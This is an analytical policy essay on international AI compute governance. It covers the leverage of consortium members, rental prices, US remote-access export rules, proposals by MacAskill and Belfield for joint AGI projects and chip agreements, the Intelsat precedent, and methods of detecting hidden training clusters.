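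Over the same period, it becomes easier to find a site for a training run of a fixed size. In May 2026 seven known sites had the 300,000 H100e needed to finish a Grok 4-sized run in 55 days, and Epoch expects many more by 2028. If a consortium restricted its members' training runs above 5×10²⁶ FLOP, members could evade the rule more easily every year. If it restricted only the largest runs at any given time, a member who wanted to train elsewhere would have to make a deal with one of perhaps half a dozen owners.

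## Which members could actually get outside compute?

American companies owned all seven of the sites known in May 2026 to be large enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's. One of them, Meta, had no cloud business, so a consortium member that wanted to train elsewhere would have needed a deal with Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle or SpaceX. Those companies had already promised much of their capacity to other customers, and the US government can forbid them to serve certain customers. A particular member may therefore be unable to get outside compute even if it is abundant worldwide.

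### Prices and shortages

AI chip rental prices rose throughout 2026. In the spring, *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices and a run on chips at both hyperscalers and neoclouds. By late October, rental prices were up 35% since January for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year, although chips normally lose value as they age.

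Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows a milder price rise for older chips. Across 75 providers, the median posted price for a group that includes the A100, H100 and H200 rose from $1.35 an hour in November 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. The median for the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45. But the listings behind each median change from month to month, and big customers don't pay posted prices. The newest chips also do more work in an hour. Epoch AI rates Nvidia's GB200 at 2.5 H100e, and at that rating $5.45 an hour comes to about $2.20 per H100e-hour.

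H100 deals with neoclouds were priced at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, the 400 million chip-hours for a run of Grok 4's size would cost about $1.1 billion, compared with $780 million at Anthropic's 2024 rate. A rich government or a leading AI company could pay that, but it would have more trouble finding 300,000 linked chips that weren't already booked.

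Large customers book capacity years ahead. Epoch AI reports testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In April, Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google. *GPU infrastructure*, a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, explains why these contracts are rigid. Lenders increasingly lend against the customer's contract rather than the hardware, which loses value quickly. They want "take-or-pay" terms, under which the customer owes minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips, and they look closely at any right to cancel at will.

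Such contracts make it hard for a newcomer to find space, but they protect whoever already has one. An AI company with years of capacity under contract still has outside compute during a shortage, while a state that starts looking on the day its partners veto a training run has to wait behind earlier customers.

New supply is also slow to arrive. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI, estimates that the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and forecasts about 370 gigawatts by 2031. Growth would slow from about 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold, mainly because of limits in chip production, including shortages of fast memory and advanced packaging. The forecasters think the industry is already producing close to its maximum, so a new data centre in one region mostly takes chips that would have gone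 to another. Electricity is also short in places. Clifford Chance notes that Ireland now requires larger data centres to generate their own renewable power and to provide backup generation or storage equal to their maximum draw from the grid.

The shortage helps a consortium that has already built its cluster, because it makes membership worth more and outside options worth less. A consortium that hasn't built yet must queue for chips like everyone else. The shortage also may not last. The enrichment market went from tight to oversupplied within a few years after 2011, and in October 2026 shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell sharply because investors worried about data-centre operators' debts. If some neoclouds have overbuilt, their chips could come back on the market cheaply.

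### How American is the world's compute?

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States has about 75% of AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. It calls for mid-sized economies, which it terms "AI bridge powers", to develop frontier models together. The estimate seems to rest on a small sample. The paper's chart for October 2025 shows 1,079,000 H100e in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries. Together these make up less than a tenth of the roughly 16 million H100e that chip companies had sold by then, and the rest may be distributed differently.

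Europe 2031 measures compute by power capacity instead, and gets a similar share for Europe but a lower one for China:

| Region | Abecassis and colleagues, 2025 | Europe 2031, current | Europe 2031, forecast for 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 75% | – | a bit under 70% |
| China | 15% | about 11% | about 15% |
| Europe | 5% (EU only) | about 5% | slightly above 5% |
| Rest of the world | – | – | about 11% |

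Power flatters China, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. In H100e its current share is only about 5%.

These shares also depend on whether one counts the chips in a country or the chips its companies own. American hyperscalers commonly build abroad, and a Microsoft data centre in Frankfurt adds to Europe's total without giving Germany control of its chips. According to Epoch AI, companies rather than states also appear to own most of the hardware that Nvidia sells as "sovereign AI", which made up about 15% of its AI sales in 2025.

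The previous section's score of 1,200 to 1,500 on Rothwell's index of market concentration, which makes ownership look fairly dispersed, is calculated with Google, Microsoft and Amazon as independent sellers. If all American owners count as one seller, the 75%, 15% and 5% shares give a score of about 5,900, much higher than enrichment scored in any year Rothwell measured. The higher score describes a buyer's position if the US government tells American companies whom they may serve, and otherwise the lower one does.

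### What the law requires now

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In guidance issued in May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters also need a licence to supply these chips to any firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the firm operates.

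For years, Chinese firms could rent access abroad to AI chips they could not buy. BIS had advised that export rules did not apply to selling computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, sold computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in the region. American officials also suspect it of diverting chips to China, and The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports a criminal investigation.

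A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, closes much of this gap. It is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the chip restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The embargo list covers 22 countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

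"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 at 8-bit precision:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP
12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A customer limited to 760 H100s would need about 2.4 years to train a model the size of GPT-4 and about 60 years to train one the size of Grok 4. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a customer can't escape the limit by spreading a run over connected sites. Small, unconnected groups of chips would still be useful for running a finished model, so the limit hampers training much more than use.

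The rule requires chip suppliers to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from the listed countries, and a refusal to answer is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping anything, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). "Knowledge" under the rule includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a data centre may also need a licence if it changes how it uses chips it already has. Operators already serving these customers above the limit must obtain a licence by mid-February 2027 to continue. Because the rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, its effect on chips that have never left the United States seems much less direct.

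The rule's legal basis is shaky. BIS used to support a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to regulate rented compute. It now maintains that its 2023 rules already banned the practice, which National Law Review contributors openly disbelieve. The rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still revise it.

The stricter proposals are not yet law:

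- The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, but the Senate has not. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.
- The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would only let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).
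- Senators are also discussing chip tracking, changes to licence reviews and closer alignment with allies' restrictions.

Private sellers also impose conditions. Nvidia has told buyers that it will no longer supply anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

A French, Indian or Brazilian company can still rent a large American cluster, because the remote-access licence applies only to customers from the listed countries. A co-owner of a shared cluster that falls out with its partners can therefore go to an American cloud, unless it is Chinese or the US government adds its country to the list.

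### Outside options by type of member

The table gives a judgment on three routes for each kind of member. "Buying from another supplier" means buying either chips from outside the American industry or a model that someone else has already trained.

| Member | Renting | Building | Buying from another supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Easy, though long contracts cause delay | Better placed than anyone else | Hardly needed |
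| China | Needs an American licence abroad above about 760 H100e; domestic clouds remain open | Possible at scale, with less efficient chips | Makes its own chips and strong open models |
| Gulf state with its own data centres | Open | Very large sites under way, on American chips and with American approval | Chinese chips, at the risk of losing American ones |
| Mid-sized European state | Open, mostly from American firms | Tens of thousands of chips now, perhaps 100,000 per site later | Foreign models |
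| Large AI company | Already rents on a huge scale | Possible with investors' money | Several competing chip designers |
| Small state | Open for modest jobs; a frontier run costs about $1 billion | Hundreds of chips | Foreign models only |

China has lost most of its ability to rent compute abroad, but it never relied on renting alone. If it holds five per cent of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, it has about 800,000. That is more than twice what it would need to finish a training run of Grok 4's size in 55 days, if enough of them are linked. The United States also allows some chip exports to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China to case-by-case review. The conditions include capping shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what American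 customers receive, and requiring the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users.

The United Arab Emirates can build far more than most states, and plans to have five gigawatts of AI data centres. But the chips are American, and the export terms can change quickly. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the country into a favoured group under the export rules. Four months later, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the remote-access rule required licences for advanced chips going there, except for those going to pre-approved entities. The Emirates might therefore have an excellent outside option one year and a poor one the next.

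The November rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but a buyer with an American parent can qualify for an exemption. An American AI company can therefore build in Malaysia on easier terms than a European one. Leading AI developers also depend less on any one chip designer than before. NDTV Profit cites a JPMorgan estimate that Nvidia's share of their future computing agreements has fallen to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025.

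Abecassis and colleagues describe reaching the AI frontier alone as close to impossible for a mid-sized European state. They project that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, and that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, up from $0.5 billion. Staying at the frontier would also take continuous research. They argue that no single bridge power could afford this without something like a wartime economy.

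That claim looks too strong for the larger states. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer already has 24,000 chips. If each is about as fast as an H100, it could do a run of Grok 4's size in about 23 months, which is too slow to compete but still a significant capability. The EU's planned "gigafactories" would have at least 100,000 chips each, and one of that size could do the same run in five and a half months. Abecassis and colleagues expected them by 2027, though Clifford Chance still calls them "proposed" and expects EU agencies to provide only about a third of the money. Europe 2031 forecasts that France alone will have 37% of Europe's compute by 2031, nearly eight gigawatts. Foreign companies may own much of it, but it would be in France.

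Renting is the quickest route for these states, and it costs less than building. Abecassis and colleagues advise against relying on it because a foreign owner could cut off access, and they have the same worry about foreign models. Freely downloadable models reduce this risk, but they trail the best closed models by three months to more than six, according to the memo. That lag may not matter to a ministry that wants an assistant for its staff, but an older model is a poor substitute for the cluster if the consortium's purpose is frontier research.

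Small states have public computing systems far too small for a frontier training run, and renting a large enough system would cost them as much as a major public works project. They can buy access to someone else's model, but on the seller's terms.

### Applying the leverage formula

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the comparison. It assumes that membership is worth 100 to each member, on that member's own scale, and that leaving carries no penalty. Leverage is then 100 minus the value of the outside option. For members that rely on American chips or clouds, a second figure covers the case where Washington refuses to let them use American compute outside the cluster.

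| Member | Outside option, American compute open | Leverage | Outside option, American compute closed | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 95 | 5 | – | – |
| Large American AI company | 85 | 15 | 15 | 85 |
| China | – | – | 70 | 30 |
| Gulf state | 65 | 35 | 25 | 75 |
| Mid-sized European state | 55 | 45 | 20 | 80 |
| Small state | 15 | 85 | 5 | 95 |

If a safety condition cost every member 40, the European state and the small state would stay, but the United States, the AI company, the Gulf state and China would leave. If American compute were closed to outsiders, the AI company and the Gulf state would also stay, but the United States and China would still leave.

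The ordering of these values is harder to dispute than the values themselves, because it follows how much compute each member controls and who has to approve its chips. A European state with a ten-year contract at an American cloud would deserve more than 55, for example, and one that fears American pressure might put its own figure much lower.

A shared cluster can most tightly bind small states that could not have trained a frontier model anyway. This is a problem for anyone hoping to use it to restrain dangerous AI. A large state or AI company has chips, engineers and money, and a large state also has armed forces and intelligence agencies. These resources make a member more able to misuse a powerful model, and most of them also make it easier for that member to leave. If a consortium admitted the United States or China on equal terms, the members it most needed to restrain would lose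 the least by leaving.

Binding small members still has some value. The cluster would give them a capability they lacked, so it is reasonable to attach conditions to it, much as Urenco did with the uranium it sold Brazil. Small states can also do harm with a finished model, and conditions on training runs do little to prevent that. This is a reason to keep the weights on the cluster.

Abecassis and colleagues avoid part of the problem by leaving out the United States and China. In a consortium of Germany, Canada, South Korea and similar states, members' alternatives to the shared cluster would be more similar and generally worse, so they could probably agree on meaningful conditions for one another. But the rules would then bind states that mostly worry about falling behind, and would not apply to the two countries with most of the compute. Even among the bridge powers, France, with nearly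 eight gigawatts on its territory, might dominate a shared cluster as it dominated Eurodif.

### Do private cloud owners restrain governments?

One reply to this asymmetry is that private companies own most of the compute counted as American. A president who wanted to train a model that the consortium had vetoed would need Microsoft, Amazon or another owner to provide the compute, and AI researchers to carry out the training run. If they refused, the outside option would be worth much less than 95.

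American companies have opposed their government's controls on compute. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration announced that May, amid protests from industry and allied governments, that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew the rule in November 2026. Even the remote-access rule seems to have been contentious inside the government. BIS described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

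But the companies that opposed the Diffusion Rule wanted to sell more chips to more customers. Their resistance kept compute available, whereas a consortium would need them to withhold it. It is little evidence of whether they would refuse their own government as a customer and give up the revenue and goodwill from such a contract.

A government would also need only one owner to agree. If four of the five cloud companies with a large enough site refused on principle, the fifth would get the whole contract. All five depend on Washington for export licences. Nvidia's refusal to supply buyers who mainly serve Chinese firms came with a warning about the Remote Access Security Act, which has not passed the Senate. A company that changes its sales policy over a bill is unlikely to hold out for long against a president. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can also require firms to give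 priority to national defence contracts.

Long contracts might slow a member seeking outside compute for a vetoed run. Clearing 300,000 linked chips for two months means displacing a customer who has paid for them, and that customer may be a leading AI company with allies in government. The delay could give critics time to object and employees time to leak or resign. If the run is urgent, a delay of even a few months is useful to the consortium.

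The owners would still control the restraint. They could apply it for commercial reasons, drop it without telling anyone, or extend it to a government they disliked but not to one they favoured, and other members of the consortium would have no vote. Private owners have much firmer control over the large AI companies that rent from them, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. A cloud company could refuse to host a run that the consortium had vetoed, and its tenant might need months to find comparable space. But the cloud company has little reason to refuse while the tenant's rent is paying for the building.

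## Could members agree to close off outside compute?

The founders of a shared cluster could ask members to promise not to train large models anywhere else. The Urenco governments made a similar promise when they agreed to keep commercial centrifuge enrichment inside their partnership. An AI consortium would be asking for more, because its strongest members already have the chips to train large models on their own.

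### MacAskill's plan

The most detailed proposal is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Several governments would sponsor and oversee a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He describes the note as closer to work in progress than a normal publication, and he has no plans to take the research further. He is sure that many of his specifics are wrong, and offers them so that others can criticise them.

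The project would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to chip production. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group so that China is more likely to join. China could buy in later, but he assumes the United States would not accept it as a founder.

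| Holder | Share of the project | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally and half by population | no clear provision |
| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | countries only; companies and individuals get profits without votes |

A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of five of the other eight founders. These decisions include which company builds the AI, when to deploy a model and whether a country is in good standing.

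Votes follow equity, but companies can't vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and everyone else voted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, a two-thirds majority by itself. Its allies would then depend entirely on the requirement for founders' consent, which is in MacAskill's summary but not in his draft treaty.

The exclusivity clause applies to all members. In the summary, they agree to ban frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty is milder. It lets a member train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approves and can verify that the model isn't gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. That threshold is twice the compute used to train Grok 4. On the earlier assumptions, it equals about 800 million chip-hours, or 110 days on 300,000 H100s. If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year, they passed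 the threshold around the end of 2025, so the clause would cover the leading companies' newest models from the day it took effect.

The project can change the threshold as AI develops, but neither changing it nor approving an outside run is on the draft's list of major decisions. Read literally, the draft would let the United States raise the threshold, or license its own companies to exceed it, with its 52% alone. Enforcement is on the list, so the United States could also block any action against itself. These may be slips in a draft that its author calls unfinished, but a clause that the strongest member can waive for itself would mainly restrain the weaker ones. MacAskill does add kill switches and divided model weights to guard against an American takeover, but these protect the project's own data centres and models and wouldn't stop a run elsewhere.

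A country outside the project is in good standing if it has verifiably not trained above the threshold without permission and has not attacked members. It may then buy access to the project's models over the internet and trade in AI products. It also gets a share of the profits and a promise that members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty. A non-member that isn't in good standing loses all AI-related trade. Members get votes, a return on their investment and the right to buy frontier chips.

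On paper, the plan acts on every term in the leverage formula. The profits and the models raise V_i, the value of taking part. The loss of trade raises C_i, the cost of leaving, and the ban and the chip rule lower O_i, the value of the outside option. But the threat of losing AI trade is weakest against the United States, the member with the most compute, because it is the biggest market for AI and home to most AI suppliers.

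### Why the plan needs a monopoly

MacAskill thinks most of the gain comes from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and from preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

MacAskill's main argument for a monopoly is that it could stop for three months to investigate a worrying result, while a developer with a rival close behind would lose its lead by doing so. He thinks that even a few months' pause at the right moment could be hugely valuable. A monopolist could also refuse to build certain dangerous applications without a competitor selling them instead, and it would have fewer copies of the model weights to protect.

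Size alone could give the project a monopoly in practice. MacAskill wants it to fund training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. If everyone else's runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would match a threefold lead in about 8 months and a tenfold lead in about 17. The project could therefore pause once or twice without a ban, but each pause would use up some of its lead, and only a ban would stop rivals from catching up in the meantime. The larger runs would also bring AGI sooner, which he says he would gladly accept in exchange for more control over the pace.

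Washington might not sign. MacAskill says the United States would benefit because allies would share the cost, lend their researchers and give American buyers priority for chips. He also suggests that allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI or start a rival project. He admits that many of these threats are far outside what governments would consider today, but expects them to become more plausible if leaders come to believe that AGI is close. He adds that the threats may not need to be very credible, since the United States would give up so little. He is probably right that this would make it easier to get the United States to sign, but giving up so little is also a reason to expect that the agreement would do little to restrain it afterwards.

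### How long Intelsat's exclusivity lasted

MacAskill takes his model from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964 that based voting power on expected use. This gave the United States 60.1% of the vote at first and guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members. For some, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay the Americans on those decisions but not block them permanently.

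The interim agreements committed members to a single global system and barred separate regional ones. The Europeans had little to lose by agreeing. They had considered threatening to build a rival network, but realised that their technology wasn't good enough and that the American government controlled all the launchers available to them. They also got a promise to renegotiate, and expected to be in a stronger position by then.

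They were right. The United States wanted to keep the ban on regional systems, but the definitive agreements, in force from 1973, kept the language of a single system while replacing the ban, less than ten years old, with a procedure for setting up others. Under the text that the Japanese space agency JAXA reprints, a member planning separate satellites for its international public telecommunications had to supply information and consult Intelsat's assembly beforehand, to ensure technical compatibility and "to avoid significant economic harm" to the global system. The same agreements capped the American vote at 40%.

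Intelsat nevertheless kept a near-monopoly of international satellite communication for more than a decade. Intersputnik, the rival the Soviet Union set up in 1971, stayed small. Competition came from domestic satellites in the 1970s and from regional systems such as Eutelsat and Arabsat in the 1980s. In the 1990s fibre-optic cables, which no satellite agreement could restrict, took over telephone traffic between fixed points.

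The United States also moved from defending exclusivity to licensing exceptions. By the mid-1980s American companies wanted to run private international satellites, and *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?* (Schwartz, 1986) covers the legal dispute over whether the consultation clause allowed it. An American regulatory text in JAXA's collection describes a compromise in which private systems could sell or lease capacity on long terms but couldn't connect it to the public telephone network except in emergencies, which protected Intelsat's main business. The executive branch conceded that no such regime could be "air-tight" and relied partly on foreign telephone authorities to police it. The consultation clause evidently had some force, since the American government limited its own companies because of it.

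Intelsat became a private company in 2001, largely because rich countries no longer supported it. Competition had forced it to cut prices for them, and its rules against price discrimination required it to give poorer countries the same cuts. The end of the Cold War had also removed much of the United States' political reason for subsidising a global network.

This history is moderately encouraging for MacAskill, who wants at least a short-term monopoly and would find a decade-long one very useful. But Intelsat's exclusivity held best while the other members couldn't have built a rival, and they loosened it as soon as they expected to be able to build one. Several of the states MacAskill has in mind can already train large models or rent the compute to do so.

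A breach could also be more serious for an AI project than for Intelsat, which lost some revenue to a second satellite network. A single undeclared training run might produce the very system that the AI project exists to control. Intelsat also operated alongside classified military satellites throughout, but an AI agreement that exempted the military would not cover the use that worries governments most. Forethought's Intelsat study does not propose a way to hold members to their commitments, and lists as an open question whether anyone could do so once one member had a decisive advantage.

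### Chips as the point of control

Enforcement might be easier further up the supply chain. If members couldn't get the chips to train outside the project, their promise not to would matter less.

Unlike data centres, advanced chipmaking depends on a few companies. Sastry and colleagues report that in 2020 Taiwan's TSMC did about 90% of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips, and Samsung did the rest. On Rothwell's index that market scores 8,200, compared with about 3,000 for enrichment in 2008. The extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on those chips took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. Some analysts think older machines could make high-end chips too, but much less efficiently. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips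 need.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would use this position as the Non-Proliferation Treaty uses nuclear exports. Article III of that treaty forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to states without IAEA safeguards. Under the chip agreement, participating states would refuse to supply large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that an international AI agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. A refused state could regain access by complying. The agreement needs only a few active participants, because the indispensable companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would not restrict ordinary computing, because the chips it covers are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made.

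His separate proposal for a joint training project also relies on chip supply and doesn't ban private training. Manufacturers would sell the newest chips to the project first, and perhaps only to the project for a time. Once the project had moved on to the next generation, it could sell its old chips to licensed companies, which could build smaller models or adapt the project's models. The project would have to order a generation ahead, because other buyers would already have booked the current generation.

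The schemes withhold different things from different people:

| Scheme | Who withholds | What | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| American export rules in late 2026 | United States | advanced chips, and large amounts of compute rented abroad | mainly China and other listed countries |
| Belfield's chip agreement | chip-producing states and other participants | large quantities of the most advanced chips | states without certified regulation of frontier AI |
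| Belfield's joint project | chip suppliers, by arrangement with governments | the newest generation, for a period | everyone outside the project |
| MacAskill's project | members, with the help of other chip-producing states | frontier chips and AI-related trade | non-members for chips; countries not in good standing for all AI trade |

MacAskill's version leaves Taiwan, where TSMC is based, out of the founding group. The project would therefore need Taiwan's government, which would have no founder's vote, to promise to stop sales that its most important company wants to make. He thinks higher overall demand for chips would make up for the lost customers.

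Belfield also argues that buyers can't evade the agreement by stockpiling chips, because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within a few years or even months. If so, chip suppliers would be in a position similar to the enrichers', because their customers would have to keep buying. The rise in A100 rents during 2026 suggests that this effect is weaker than Belfield claims, since old chips evidently remain useful when supply is short. A state cut off from new chips would fall behind the frontier, but it could keep training at the level it had already reached.

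### Finding a hidden cluster

A ban on large training runs works only if violations are likely to be caught. Both papers start with a registry in which every advanced chip would have its own identifier, and makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin with: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. In a later stage, the last recorded holder would be responsible for any missing chip, and inspectors would check holdings at random.

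A rough calculation shows why random checks could work. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 90,000 H100s if a cheat is willing to spend a year on it. If those chips came out of a registered world stock of 31 million, the missing share *q* would be about 0.3%. The chance that an inspector who asks to see *n* randomly chosen chips will find at least one missing is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 1,000 chips, P is about 95%, which is a small inspection for such a large industry. But the formula holds only if the records are otherwise perfect. If owners lose track of 0.3% of their chips through breakage and bad paperwork, the inspector will find chips missing whether or not anyone is cheating. The check also shows only that chips are missing, and somebody would then have to find them.

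Sastry and colleagues suggest several ways to detect secret clusters. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 100 megawatts of electricity by Belfield's figures, and satellites can spot a building of that size. But most large data centres contain ordinary servers and look much the same from above as AI clusters, and a determined state could build underground at extra cost. Cloud companies could report customers who use very large amounts of compute. Network traffic helps to distinguish uses, because a cluster that serves a model to the public constantly exchanges data with the internet, while one that is training mostly reads data stored on site. A chip factory would be harder to hide than a cluster, because it would have to buy specialised machines and materials from a few suppliers.

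Features built into chips could also help enforce an agreement. An inspector could check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply, which takes longer if the chip is farther away than its owner claims. Designers could limit the connections between chips so that nobody could link thousands of them into a training cluster. They could also make a chip slow down or stop unless its digital certificate is regularly renewed, or prevent large runs from starting until several parties approve, which Belfield compares to distributing a veto. All of these features need more research, and they would apply only to chips made after the design work is finished.

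### What the controls would miss

**Chips already sold.** An embargo only stops new sales, and buyers already had about 31 million H100e by mid-2026. If the world total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a country with 5% of the world's compute that could buy no more would have less than 2% after one year and about 0.7% after two. All its chips would still work, though. The chip-producing allies' leverage over the United States has the same weakness. Forethought's Intelsat study notes that American dependence on foreign suppliers could end once the United States owns enough chips to develop AGI. To restrain existing clusters, governments would have to regulate the data centres, most of which belong to American companies.

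**China's own production.** Belfield wrote in 2024 that China was years if not decades away from a domestic supply of advanced chips. That may still be true of the very best chips. But Chinese companies probably had about 800,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and China could do a run at MacAskill's threshold in under six months by linking a quarter of them together. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying access to chips also strengthens the incentive to build a supply chain free of American involvement, which would make chips less useful as a means of control later. If China ignored a ban, the project's members would have a competitor, and so would lack the monopoly that MacAskill considers essential.

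**Efficiency.** Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed falls by two-thirds a year. After two years, a model that once took 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 10²⁶, and a cheat could train it in a year on 10,000 H100s instead of 90,000. If the world stock had grown to 210 million H100e by then, an inspector would have to check about 60,000 chips for the same 95% chance of detecting the cheating. The project could lower its threshold to compensate, as MacAskill's draft allows, but it would then have to oversee many more companies and universities.

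Sastry and colleagues reply that the frontier advances too, and that the most capable models will still need enormous clusters. Controls on compute can therefore still cover whoever has those models, even as older capabilities spread. This helps if the danger lies in being first, but much less if a capability is dangerous in anyone's hands. Some specialised models also need far less compute than any likely threshold. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP, or a ten-thousandth of MacAskill's limit.

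A ban on outside compute could give too much power to whoever runs it. Belfield estimates that his joint project would reduce the number of frontier developers from about four to about one. He calls this an additional concentration of power and wants oversight by Congress and the courts. Sastry and colleagues say that, in the worst case, an oppressive or illegitimate government could take over a single organisation that controls AI. Remote switches on chips could be hacked, or their controllers could use them against political opponents. The agreement would also divide states into those allowed to hold large amounts of compute and those that are not, and many governments already object to a similar division under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield expects Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in particular to resent this.

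This last objection applies even if the ban succeeds. The better the controls work, the more it matters who holds them, and under MacAskill's terms that would mostly be the United States.

### What does joint ownership add?

If an exclusivity clause or a chip embargo provides the restraint, governments might not need to own a cluster together. They could set a limit on training runs, require permission to exceed it, and leave the data centres in private hands. Belfield's chip agreement works this way and doesn't depend on his joint project. The nuclear precedent also suggests that joint ownership may be unnecessary. The Nuclear Suppliers Group limited the spread of enrichment plants without owning any, while Urenco and Eurodif did comparatively little to restrain anyone.

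The usual reply is that a shared cluster gives states a reason to accept the ban. The invented values from the previous section can illustrate how much difference this makes. Training freely outside is worth 95 to the United States, 55 to a mid-sized European state and 15 to a small state. If they obey a ban with no shared cluster, each gets 15 from small models and other people's products. Using a shared cluster is worth 100 to each, but the safety condition reduces this to 60. A state will obey if the penalty for refusing is at least as large as the value it would gain by training outside instead of obeying.

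| Member | Penalty needed without a shared cluster | Penalty needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80 | 35 |
| Mid-sized European state | 40 | none |
| Small state | none | none |

The small state would accept a ban without any inducement. The European state would resist a bare ban but accept one that came with a cluster. The cluster more than halves the penalty needed for the United States, but somebody would still have to impose a penalty of 35 on the strongest party in the agreement. So the cluster seems most useful for states in the middle, which have real alternatives to it, but worse ones.

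A reward doesn't have to be a share in the project, though. MacAskill proposes giving non-members access to models and part of the profits, but no vote. Iran's experience with Eurodif also shows that a shareholder can own a tenth of a plant and get none of its product. A vote, if the rules protect it, adds influence over how the project treats its members later. That influence matters much more once a ban is in force, because a state that has given up its own training has no alternative to the project.

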